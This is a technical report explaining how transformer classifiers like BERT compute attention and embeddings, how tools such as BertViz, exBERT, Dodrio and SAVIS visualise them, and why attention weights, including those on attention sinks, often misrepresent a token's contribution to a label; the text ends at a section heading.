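# Attention and embedding visualisation for transformer classifiers, and what it can explain to non-experts

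## How a transformer classifier turns a text into a label

A transformer classifier is a neural network that sorts texts or images into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. To classify a text, it computes embeddings and attention weights, both of which can be visualised. Embeddings, also called representations, are long lists of numbers that stand for each word. Attention weights are the proportions in which each word's embedding takes in information from the other words. Attention can be drawn as lines between words, a grid or coloured text, and embeddings as a map with a dot for each word or text. Developers use both kinds of visualisation to inspect their models, and many researchers have offered attention weights as explanations of a model's decisions. Whether these visualisations can show people without training in machine learning why a text got its label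 is contested.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They remarked in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models", since parts of their network seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences. Judging whether it does requires knowing what the attention weights are applied to and what the network does with the result.

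### From words to lists of numbers

Developers usually build a text classifier by adapting BERT, a transformer from Google, to their own labels. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues describe in *BERT* (2018), the model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, so a rare word that isn't in the vocabulary is split into several pieces. Two special tokens are also added, [CLS] (for "classification") at the front and [SEP] (for "separator") to mark the end of a text.

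Take the sentence "The plot was not boring". With the special tokens it makes seven: [CLS], "the", "plot", "was", "not", "boring", [SEP].

Each token then gets an initial representation, which in BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, is a list of 768 numbers. It is the sum of three lists: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. The position must be added because attention on its own ignores order. Without it, "The plot was not boring" and "Was the plot not boring" would produce the same result. Vaswani and colleagues computed the position numbers from sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results when the numbers were learned during training instead.

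At this stage, "boring" has the same representation as it would in "The plot was very boring", where it is in the same position, so the representation does not yet reflect the "not". Only the layers that follow combine information from different words in the sentence.

### Queries, keys, values and the attention weights

BERT-base has 12 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. Information moves from one token to another only in the attention step.

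The component that does this is an attention head. It multiplies each token's representation by three matrices, whose entries training has set, and so obtains three shorter lists of numbers per token: a query, a key and a value. To work out what token *i* receives, the head takes the query of *i* and the key of every token *j*, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when query and key point the same way. A function known as the softmax then turns the dot products into shares:

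$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token *j* for token *i*, and *d* is the number of entries in a query. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the weights for each *i* sum to 1. The $\sqrt{d}$ is there for the sake of training: dot products of long lists tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones push the softmax into a range where training hardly moves. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted average of the values:

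$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

An attention view shows the attention weights $\alpha$ but not the value vectors $v$, which is one reason a token's weight can differ from its influence on the label.

Suppose a very small sentiment classifier has a single head and receives the input "The plot was not boring". From [CLS], the head gives a weight of 0.60 to [SEP], 0.20 to "boring", 0.15 to "not" and 0.05 to the remaining tokens combined. All numbers in this example are invented. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scaled dot products, a lead of about 1.1 is enough to give [SEP] three times the weight of "boring". The weights must sum to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it, and the head cannot withhold weight from every token.

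The weights from [CLS] are one row of a grid with seven rows and seven columns, since every token has its own query. A real model has many such grids. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, arguing that a single head can form only one average and so blurs together things that several heads could keep apart. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, which makes 144 grids, or 7,056 weights for a five-word sentence. Each layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies them by another matrix to produce 768 numbers per token. For the larger version of BERT, Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counts 384 different patterns per input. Anyone who shows a single sentence with some words coloured in has picked one of these patterns or merged several.

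### The rest of the layer

After attention comes the feed-forward step. It handles each token separately and applies the same calculation to all of them, in the original transformer

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In BERT-base, the feed-forward layer expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768. This step passes no information between tokens, but it can greatly change what a token's representation stands for, and attention weights don't show that change.

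The layer adds each step's output to the representation that went into that step, rather than replacing it, and then rescales the sum. This addition, called the residual connection, carries the representation of "boring" forward through all 12 layers, even past heads in which no token gives the word any weight. Researchers now call the running sum the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

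By the tenth layer, the list of numbers at the position of "boring" also contains information from "not", "plot" and the special tokens. A drawing of attention at that layer still labels the position "boring", so it is easy to miss that a line between [CLS] and "boring" connects to this mixture.

### From [CLS] to a label

After the last layer, the classifier uses only the final representation of [CLS]. Devlin and colleagues multiply it by a matrix *W* with one row of 768 numbers per class. Each row yields one raw score, the logit of that class, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit *z* is enough. The probability of the positive class is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the label is positive when *z* is above zero.

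[CLS] has to be trained to summarise a text. BERT's first round of training hides 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. The network also learns to tell from [CLS] whether one passage follows another. Devlin and colleagues caution that after this round [CLS] is still not a meaningful representation of a sentence. It becomes useful through fine-tuning, in which a developer adds *W* and trains the whole network, some 110 million parameters, on texts with known labels. For two classes *W* has only 1,536 entries, and most of what turns BERT into a sentiment classifier is small changes to the rest of the network.

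The toy classifier outputs a positive-class logit of 0.60, which corresponds to a probability of 65%, so the label is positive, with fairly low confidence. The logit matches the 0.60 weight on [SEP] only by coincidence, since the logit is a score and the weight is a share of an average.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) studies a trained sentiment classifier much like the toy. The classifier has one layer and several heads, but no feed-forward step or residual connections. It takes its score from [CLS] and labels a review positive if the score is above zero, and it still performed well on the reviews in the study. The toy follows the same plan with one head, so its logit is the head's output for [CLS] multiplied by the numbers of the final layer. In a model this small, one can write down exactly how each attention weight enters the score. Lopardo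 and colleagues do not claim the same for deeper models, where the approximations that work in one layer may accumulate.

### Classifying by prompt

BERT is an encoder, so every token can give weight to every other token, before or after it. In a generative model such as GPT-2, a token can give weight only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model is trained to predict the next token. Many people now use generative models for classification too. The user writes a prompt with an instruction, the list of labels, perhaps a few solved examples, and the text to classify. The model then generates the label token by token, like any other text. This method needs no fine-tuning, [CLS] token or classification layer.

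Neither approach is more accurate on every task, and *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) describes the question as still open. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with two prompted models that newer ones have since surpassed. On film reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only instructions, scored 96.45 and the best encoder 94.84 on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts all classes equally. On news topics, Claude scored 91.35 and the best encoder 94.63. Classifying a million film reviews cost about $33 with the encoder and about $1,175 with Claude.

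In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) found that the best prompted model scored 0.642 out of 1, while plain encoders scored no more than 0.450. Synthetic training examples and a reweighted training objective closed most of the gap, with answers up to a thousand times faster. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a study of signs of anxiety in social media posts, an encoder of BERT-base size came within 1.5 points of the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. Encoders are therefore still useful, at least where someone has labelled data and a large number of texts to sort.

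The difference matters a good deal for visualisation. Vig built his tool for BERT and GPT-2. *AttentionViz* (2023) covers those two and a vision transformer, whose tokens are square patches of an image. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020), made for fine-tuned classifiers of the BERT type, is the closest to the subject of this report and displays the class probabilities next to the attention. All three tools need access to the model's internals. A commercial service that runs a prompted model typically returns the label or, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, at best some likelihood figures that do not compare well between providers. Even with full access, the attention weights behind a prompted label would spread over the instruction and the solved examples as well as the text, and there would be no single [CLS] row to colour in.

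### Who is asking, and what

"How does it work?" can mean at least three things. One is how such models work in general, and the answer is the process described above, which is the same for every classifier built on BERT. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of explanation for generative models, on a web page where learners can watch GPT-2 compute its next token.

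People may also ask what this particular model does in general, such as how it treats "not" across thousands of reviews or whether it marks down every review that mentions subtitles. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) calls a description of a whole model a global explanation, and an account of a single input a local explanation. For the toy model, the local question is why "The plot was not boring" came out positive, and perhaps why at only 65%.

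An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. Someone may know the softmax formula and have no idea whether "not" raised or lowered the score. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), people tend to want to know how a system works while they are learning to use it, and why it did something in a given case once they are using it.

Who asks for an explanation also matters. Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, divide users into developers and AI researchers, domain experts, and lay users. A developer wants to find faults and fix them. A domain expert, such as a physician using a classifier for clinical notes, knows the subject of the texts but not machine learning, and has to decide whether to rely on the label. The non-expert of most concern here is the person affected by the decision, such as an applicant whose loan a bank turns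 down. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, point out that such a person may want to challenge the decision or learn what to do differently next time, and that the lender may not want to help, for fear that applicants will manipulate the system.

These groups are a convenience. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that sorting people by role conflates what they know with what they need, and that scales from novice to expert leave out what people know from experience. Tomsett and colleagues allow for overlap: a driver with a route-planning app operates the system, acts on its output and is affected by the result. A machine-learning engineer can also be refused a loan. Still, the distinction shows up in the systems for inspecting attention, which Cho and colleagues observe are typically aimed at researchers and practitioners and often require deep background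 knowledge to use well.

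## Attention views and what experts use them for

An attention view is a drawing of attention weights in which each line, cell or tint stands for one weight or several merged together. Even the toy sentence has thousands of weights in BERT-base, so most views omit or merge many of them. The weights that remain determine what a researcher can learn from the view.

### Lines, grids and overviews

The best-known attention view draws lines between words. Vig's tool BertViz prints the sentence in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right. A heavier line means a larger weight, and the colour identifies the head. Selecting one token leaves only the lines that start from it. For the toy's single head, selecting [CLS] would leave a heavy line to [SEP], lighter ones to "boring" and "not", and four that are almost invisible. The lines suit the narrow question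 of which tokens a given token takes in information from in a given head.

*EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) draws similar curves and adds a small matrix of heads and tokens, which makes it easy to see whether several heads attend to the same word. Users can also replace a word with a [MASK] token, or search an annotated book for tokens whose representations resemble a chosen one. The search helps users work out what a token represents at a given layer. Hoover et al. argue that reading attention patterns without knowing this can lead to faulty interpretations.

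Lines between tokens tangle as texts get longer, whereas a grid gives every pair of tokens its own cell. *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses coloured grids. They are good for recognising a head's overall attention pattern. If every token gives its weight to the token before it, a stripe appears next to the diagonal, and if nearly all of them give it to [SEP], the grid has a single dark column.

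Even grids become unreadable for long texts. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2,233-token Wikipedia article, whose grid has almost five million cells. The paper's tool, SAVIS, merges the tokens into 50 sentences and draws one dot per pair. Users can select a pair to see the attention weights between their tokens.

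All of this requires the researcher to know which head to look at. The "model view" in BertViz helps with that choice by showing all heads as thumbnails in a table, with one row per layer and one column per head. In Vig's example, a model decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. The heads of interest are the ones that connect the two sentences, and their thumbnails stand out by a cross-hatched shape.

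Dodrio (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) replaces the thumbnails with circles. A red circle marks a head whose weights correspond to the sentiment or importance of words, a blue circle marks one whose weights correspond to grammar, and a large circle marks an "important" head. By default, a head's importance is its largest weight, averaged across the dataset, so a large circle marks a head that concentrates its weight, whether or not the prediction depends on that head. Dodrio also offers a measure based on gradients, which indicate how much a result changes when a quantity changes slightly. T3-Vis also ranks heads by gradients, and lets the user remove a head with a click to see the effect on a selected example.

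Two further views serve less common purposes. BertViz's "neuron view" displays the entries of the query and key behind each weight, for researchers who want to know how a head produces its pattern. *AttentionViz* shows a head's behaviour across many inputs by plotting queries and keys together on one map. Since a weight is large when query and key point the same way, clusters on the map suggest which kinds of tokens a head tends to link.

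### Coloured text and image overlays

Non-experts are most likely to see attention shown as coloured text, where the sentence stays in reading order and each word has a background tint. The tint can show only one number per token, so someone has to choose which number to show. For a BERT classifier, the obvious choice is the row of attention weights from [CLS], because the final layer takes [CLS] as its input.

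AttViz, described by Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues in *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces* (2021), instead colours each token by the weight it gives to itself, which is the diagonal of the grid. They consider this weight a possible sign of the token's relevance and recommend the tool for tasks such as detecting hate speech, in which single words often determine the class. The diagonal would be a poor guide in the toy classifier, because the weight that "boring" gives to itself affects only the average at the position of "boring", and with a single layer that average doesn't affect the label. In a deeper model it can affect the label through later layers, but the colours don't show how.

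The main example from Škrlj and colleagues is a BERT model that sorts BBC news into five topics and classifies 96% of whole articles correctly. In one short segment about British homes and spending, labelled business, "trillion" and "uk" had high weights in some heads, and the model gave politics nearly as high a probability as business. The weights are not tied to any class, so a reader who links "trillion" to business and "uk" to politics is adding an interpretation that the weights don't provide. In the first version of their paper, Škrlj and colleagues also noted that the tool emphasised the first token in most documents. They suspected that this was left over from BERT's initial training, or that it happened because the first word can carry a lot of a sentence's meaning.

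For a vision transformer, the tool displays attention as a transparent colour overlay on the image instead of as coloured text. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, yields 196 patches. The tool takes the row of weights from [CLS], arranges the 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid and stretches the grid to the size of the image. The overlay shows which regions receive the most weight. When the grid is stretched, smoothing between patches can produce a soft outline that seems to follow the edge of a dog or a car, although each weight covers a block of 256 pixels.

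### Choices between the model and the screen

Two developers can produce very different attention views from the same model and sentence, mostly because of a few decisions that they rarely note on the finished picture.

The treatment of special tokens is probably the most consequential of them. exBERT has a switch that hides attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. In *exBERT*, the page that accompanies the code, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann explain that a head often attends to these tokens as a way of doing nothing. Hiding them makes sense for comparing words, but if a tool also rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the numbers change. In the toy sentence, [CLS] gives 0.60 of its attention to [SEP], which leaves 0.40 for everything else. Rescaling then raises the weight on "boring" from 0.20 to 0.20/0.40, or 0.50.

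| Token | Weight from [CLS] | After dropping [SEP] and rescaling | Strength of colour, if the largest remaining weight gets the darkest |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.60 | not displayed | not displayed |
| "boring" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 100% |
| "not" | 0.15 | 0.375 | 75% |
| the other four together | 0.05 | 0.125 | 25% |

In the last column, "boring" has the darkest colour available, and a reader can't tell that the head gave three times as much weight to a token that is no longer shown. The words are still ranked correctly by weight, and "boring" still has a third more weight than "not", but the reader can't see that the two words together supplied barely a third of the average.

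The last step in the table, fitting the colour scale to the largest weight, can mislead someone comparing two texts, because the same shade can stand for different weights. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens, 0.01 for each. A scale fitted to that text would give every word the darkest shade, while a fixed scale from 0 to 1 would leave the whole text almost white. Dodrio also omits lines for weights below a threshold, which tidies the drawing but makes a diffuse head look more selective than it is.

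Merging heads by averaging their weights nearly erases a strong signal that comes from only one of them. In BERT-base, which has 144 heads, a token that gets a weight of 0.90 from one head and nothing from the others has an average weight of about 0.006. Seo and colleagues therefore use the maximum. They score a pair of sentences by the largest weight between any token of one and any token of the other, in any head of any layer. This preserves strong signals, but one large weight anywhere in the model is enough for a high score, and long sentences have more chances of containing one. AttViz lets the user choose between the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and entropy (a measure of spread) across heads.

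Each row of an attention matrix holds the weights that one token assigns to all tokens, and these sum to 1. A column holds the weights that one token receives from all tokens, which can sum to anything from 0 to the number of tokens. A word can therefore appear dark in a view of column sums because many other words attend to it, even if [CLS] assigns it almost no weight.

Tokens are often pieces of words, so showing attention for whole words requires a rule for combining the pieces' weights. Suppose BERT had split "boring" into two pieces, with weights of 0.12 and 0.08 from [CLS]. Adding them gives 0.20, which ranks the word above "not" at 0.15, while averaging them gives 0.10, which ranks it below. For weights that a word receives, the sum is easier to defend because the row still adds up to 1. AttViz displays the pieces separately, so it doesn't need such a rule.

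### What experts have found about heads

Researchers have mostly used these tools to find out what individual heads do. Heads that attend by position are the easiest to recognise. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), by Vig and Yonatan Belinkov, shows a GPT-2 head that gives most of its weight to the previous token. Hoover and colleagues found a BERT head that gives most of its weight to the next token. To check that the pattern held beyond one sentence, they searched *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 closest matches to the head's output, and in all 50 the largest weight went to the following word.

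Vig used the neuron view to examine a GPT-2 head whose attention weights decrease with distance. The queries were almost the same for every word, so the pattern hardly depended on the text. A handful of entries in the queries and keys seemed to produce most of the pattern. Vig suggested that altering those entries might let a developer control how far back the head attends, but did not test this.

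Other heads follow grammatical relations. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with grammatical annotations. For each word, they treated the token to which a head gave the most weight as the word's predicted grammatical partner, then counted how often the prediction was right. As Hoover and colleagues summarise the results, individual heads matched relations such as that between a preposition and its object with high accuracy, although nobody had trained BERT on grammar. Many heads also appeared to duplicate one another. Dodrio uses the same method for its blue circles but scores each head only on the relation it predicts most accurately, so a very blue head may still be useless for other relations.

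These results come from many sentences, which makes them stronger evidence than a single example. Wang and colleagues also describe a film review in which "it" refers to "film", and point to a head that puts much of the attention weight for "it" on "film". With 144 heads to browse, a user has a good chance of finding one that links almost any two words. A case like this is a reason to test the head on more sentences, but it is weak evidence of the head's role until someone does.

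Hoover and colleagues also found that choosing heads by the weight they give to an interesting word can select the wrong ones. They hid the verb "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and examined what one layer's heads encoded about the missing word. Together, the heads indicated a verb with a direct object, here "din", but no single head detected direct objects. The researchers then picked the six heads that gave "din" the most weight, as most people using an attention view would, and found that this group mainly detected objects of prepositions. A different pair of heads came closer to the direct-object pattern but still confused it with another relation.

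Having a recognisable role also doesn't make a head necessary. Seo and colleagues cite two experiments from 2019 in which researchers removed heads from trained models. In one, 10 of 48 encoder heads were enough to maintain a translation model's quality. In the other, they could remove up to 60% of heads without much loss.

These tools have shown less about how heads change when a developer fine-tunes a model for classification. Li and colleagues designed T3-Vis to help with this by letting a user load versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Their case study examined the heads, in order of importance, of a BERT model fine-tuned to pick out the most informative sentences of a news article. In some of the top heads, each token's weight went to other occurrences of the same word. Almost all the weight from "photo", for example, went to other instances of "photo". In other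 important heads, more weight went to tokens in the same sentence or to neighbouring tokens. Models built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, behaved similarly. This makes the patterns more credible, but the case study can't show whether fine-tuning produced them, because it doesn't include the same heads from before fine-tuning.

The most quoted use of BertViz concerns bias. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and let it continue. The continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" the doctor. Vig then found a head in which "She" gave a large weight to "nurse" while "He" gave more to "doctor", and concluded that the model may encode gender bias. The bias is visible in the continuations alone, but the attention view also shows which head might be responsible. Confirming this would require changing that head and checking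 whether the continuations change. Vig listed changing attention as a feature for a future version.

Circuit analysis, which tries to trace how several components of a model together produce a behaviour, uses attention patterns in much the same way. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers and described induction heads. If a word has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head gives weight to whatever followed it then and makes the model more likely to predict the same continuation. This works because a head in an earlier layer has passed information from each token to the next, so the position head that looks trivial in a drawing is half of a mechanism. To find this, Elhage and colleagues examined more than the attention weights. They separately analysed the matrices that determine where a head's weight goes and the matrices that determine what it passes on, and an attention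 view covers only the first.

### Evaluations of the tools

Experts have clearly found things with attention views, but there is much less evidence on whether they find more with a given tool than without it. Most tool papers support their claims with examples the developers chose. Vig presents three use cases, Hoover and colleagues one case study, and Škrlj and colleagues worked examples. Wang and colleagues give three case studies, say they plan a user study, and note that little work has tested whether such tools are effective. *AttentionViz* includes expert feedback as well as application scenarios.

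Li and colleagues did more to involve users. They interviewed five language-technology researchers before designing T3-Vis and later demonstrated it to a focus group of 20. The group liked the way it displays attention in long documents, and some members worried about the information lost when the tool flattens representations into a map. But they were judging a demonstration rather than their own use of the tool. In one of the two case studies, colleagues looked for the reasons behind wrong topic labels. One text about jobs in Michigan had been labelled as sport because it listed hockey and football players among the occupations. The highlighting that led them to this explanation was based on gradients rather than attention.

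Only Seo and colleagues compared several tools on a task with measurable results. In their study, a generative model rated public comments about a US environmental law on four aspects of the relationship between the public and an organisation, such as trust. Twenty participants spent 60 minutes looking for the model's mistakes and revising its prompt. The model's accuracy was 77.5% at the start.

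| Tool | Errors identified | Minutes to identify an error | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visualisation | 1.5 | 46.3 | 83.13% |
| BertViz | 5.3 | 11.5 | 86.25% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 | 8.8 | 87.75% |
| SAVIS | 7.2 | 7.9 | 88.50% |
| SAVIS and BertViz together | 8.8 | 8.3 | 91.75% |

The difference between having a visualisation and having none is large, at least in the number of errors, but the differences between tools are much smaller. SAVIS's lead over Dodrio in accuracy was three ratings out of 400 (100 comments with four ratings each). Seo and colleagues, who built SAVIS, do not report how they assigned participants to tools or whether the differences are statistically significant. The benefit was also small on a second set of 230 product reviews, where accuracy started at 82.5% and ended at 83.10% without a visualisation and 84.95% with SAVIS.

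Their case studies have a different weakness. Public relations practitioners noticed that the model had rated trust as absent in a comment declaring "strong support" for the law, and that the sentence containing that phrase had a score of only 0.06 in the step that produced the rating. They changed the prompt so that the model wrote out its reasoning first, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 94%. People often ask for written reasoning without looking at attention, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from using the view. No one tested whether the low score had caused the wrong rating. The study does suggest that attention views can help people improve a prompt, though this is a more modest result than explaining a decision.

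### Which tools are still maintained

BertViz is the best maintained of the older tools. PyPI's *BertViz* page lists version 1.4.1 as the latest release, and the tool works with most models from the Hugging Face library. A list entry reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* page dates the last code change to January 2026. SourcePulse's *bertviz by jessevig* entry shows that nearly 8,000 users have bookmarked the project. BertViz is still a tool for short texts, and its neuron view supports only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

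According to a May 2024 Ecosyste.ms record, *Exploring attention weights in transformer-based models with linguistic knowledge*, Dodrio's code had last changed in October 2023. exBERT is at version 0.9 and has never had a formal release. Hugging Face (2020) hosts an exBERT demo whose build file dates from February 2020, and the model families exBERT supports are about as old.

The BertViz page also warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions directly. For users who want to know how the input influenced the output, it suggests saliency methods, which score the input tokens by their effect on the result.

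## Attention weight and contribution to the decision

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector goes into a head's average. The token's effect on the label also depends on what that vector contains and on what the classifier does with the average. The toy classifier combines these two factors into one number per token, the amount the token would add to the positive logit if it had all the weight. This number is +6 for "not", −1.5 for "boring" and 0 for every other token. Multiplying it by the attention weight gives the token's contribution, the amount by which the token raises or lowers the positive logit.

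| Token | Weight from [CLS] | Effect on the positive logit at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "boring" | 0.20 | −1.5 | −0.30 |
| "not" | 0.15 | +6 | +0.90 |
| the other four together | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | +0.60 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 0.60, which corresponds to the 65% probability. [SEP] has the most attention weight but contributes nothing. "Boring" has the second most and lowers the logit. The review is classified as positive because of "not", which has the least weight of the three. An attention view that hides [SEP] would give "boring" the darkest colour, and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier treats "boring" as a positive word.

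In symbols, the final layer multiplies the head's output by a list of numbers *w*, and the product can be split by token:

$$z = w \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(w \cdot v_j), \qquad c_j = \alpha_j\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

The split is exact only because the toy has a single layer and nothing but a multiplication after it.

The contributions also show a flaw in the toy model. Because it has only one layer, the value vector of "not" depends only on the word and its position, so "not" would also push "The plot was not good" towards positive. The model's label is right, but for a bad reason, and the attention weights don't show this.

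### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight does not show the size of what the token passes on, whether it raises or lowers a score, or which class's score it affects.

Lopardo and colleagues point to an extreme case in their one-layer classifier. If the final layer turns a token's value vector into 0, the token's attention weight has no influence on the output, however large it is. Neither the average nor the maximum weight over heads can mark a word as evidence against the label, because the softmax never produces a negative number. In one review they use as an illustration, both scores rank "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods they tried does.

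Attention weights are not specific to a class, which matters most when there are several labels. In a classifier with five news topics, the word "trillion" might raise the logit for business, lower the one for sport and leave the other three unchanged, but its attention weight is the same for all five.

Even a full account of contributions doesn't show whether the evidence was good. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) defines an item's contribution as the vector $\alpha v$, before the final layer. Whether that contribution helps the prediction depends on its direction, the other items and the rest of the network. Yu and Ha trained a model to scale each of these vectors by a factor between 0.05 and 1. On a task of picking out passages that support an answer, the average factor was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distracting ones. Attention had evidently given weight to passages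 whose contributions the model did better to reduce.

### Attention sinks

[SEP] in the toy example is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but passes on little information. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define sinks by this mismatch in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, because important words can also receive high weights. In BERT, the sinks are mostly [CLS] in early layers, [SEP] in middle layers, and punctuation in late layers. In generative models, the usual sink is the first token. In vision transformers, it is often a patch of empty background, which can leave a bright spot in the corner of an overlay.

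In one test that Su and colleagues describe, a token is a sink if the weights it receives from all tokens add up to more than τ times the average total. Each row of the grid sums to 1, so the average column total is also 1. One study set τ to 1,000, which a token can exceed only in a text of more than 1,000 tokens, so finding sinks in film reviews requires a much lower threshold. Because the test uses only attention weights, it would also flag an important word that every other token attends to.

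Hiding [CLS] and [SEP], as exBERT can, therefore removes only some of the sinks, because full stops and commas stay on the screen. A reader who sees a dark comma cannot tell whether it separates two important clauses or just receives the head's spare weight.

A sink with a contribution of 0 can still affect the decision. If [SEP] is removed from the toy example and the other tokens' scores stay the same, the softmax distributes all the weight among those tokens, multiplying each of their weights by 2.5. The logit rises from 0.60 to 1.50, and the probability of the positive class from 65% to 82%. [SEP] had lowered the logit by reducing the other tokens' weights, even though its own contribution was 0. A method that treats the attention weights as fixed will miss this effect.

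### Why sinks form

The most common explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even if no token is relevant. If most of the weight goes to a token with a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero and the residual connection carries the old representation forward almost unchanged. As this explanation predicts, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token's keys are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce a large weight.

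Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head puts almost all its weight on the token that marks the start of the text. Of the tokens in their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the start token.

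This explains how a head can idle, but not why so many do. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, goes to the first token. They argue that deep networks would otherwise mix the tokens too thoroughly. Each averaging step makes the tokens' representations more alike, and after enough steps the differences between words would be lost. To test this, they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further when they removed the start token. Their explanation also implies that sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both.

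*What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) argues that a sink is a fixed point of reference that helps the network keep a stable coordinate system for its representations, rather than a by-product of the architecture. The paper identifies three kinds of reference frame in different architectures and links them to different sink patterns. This link is a correlation, and it seems compatible with the view that the same tokens also let heads idle.

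More recent work looks at what happens just before a sink appears. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's representation vector suddenly becomes very long around layer 2, the same layer where the attention weight jumps, though timing alone can't establish the cause. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) finds that the representations briefly reorganise two to three layers before the sink appears. In its experiments, altering this reorganisation while holding the current layer's attention fixed changes how strongly sinks form later.

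Attention sinks may have no single cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to a particular set of components, but notes that other models form sinks without one or another of them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a weaker type, found across 11 model families, that arises in the middle layers and may last for only some of them. Nearly all of this research concerns generative models, in which tokens cannot attend to later tokens. BERT's tokens attend in both directions, so the details may not apply to classifiers built on it, although the softmax argument should.

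### Weighting by the length of the value vector

The simplest correction puts back the size that the attention weight leaves out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token *i* as a sum with one vector per token,

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where *f* turns a representation into a value vector and then applies the matrix that follows the heads. Instead of $\alpha_{ij}$, they score token *j* by $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, the length of its vector in the sum. For several heads, they add the vectors first and measure the length afterwards, so that heads which pull in opposite directions cancel.

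They applied this to BERT-base and 992 passages from Wikipedia. Special tokens and punctuation dominated when measured by attention weight, as earlier research had found, but contributed little when measured by vector length. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), so the vector tends to be short where the weight is large. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.06. These results support the idling explanation for BERT. They also fit an earlier finding, cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, that changing the weight on [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions of hidden words.

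BERT also reduces the contribution of very common words, such as "the", through the length of their value vectors. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while its attention weight showed no such relationship. An attention view therefore can't show this reduction.

But a vector's length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against the label. If each value vector in the toy example were a single number, the scores would be 0.90 for "not", 0.30 for "boring" and 0 for [SEP]. This ranks the tokens better than the attention weights do, but "boring" still looks like support for the label. A long vector may also have no effect on the decision, because it may point in a direction that the final layer doesn't use. The method also covers only one attention step at a time. Kobayashi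 and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, so their figures describe how it processes language in general, not how it classifies text.

### Mixing across layers

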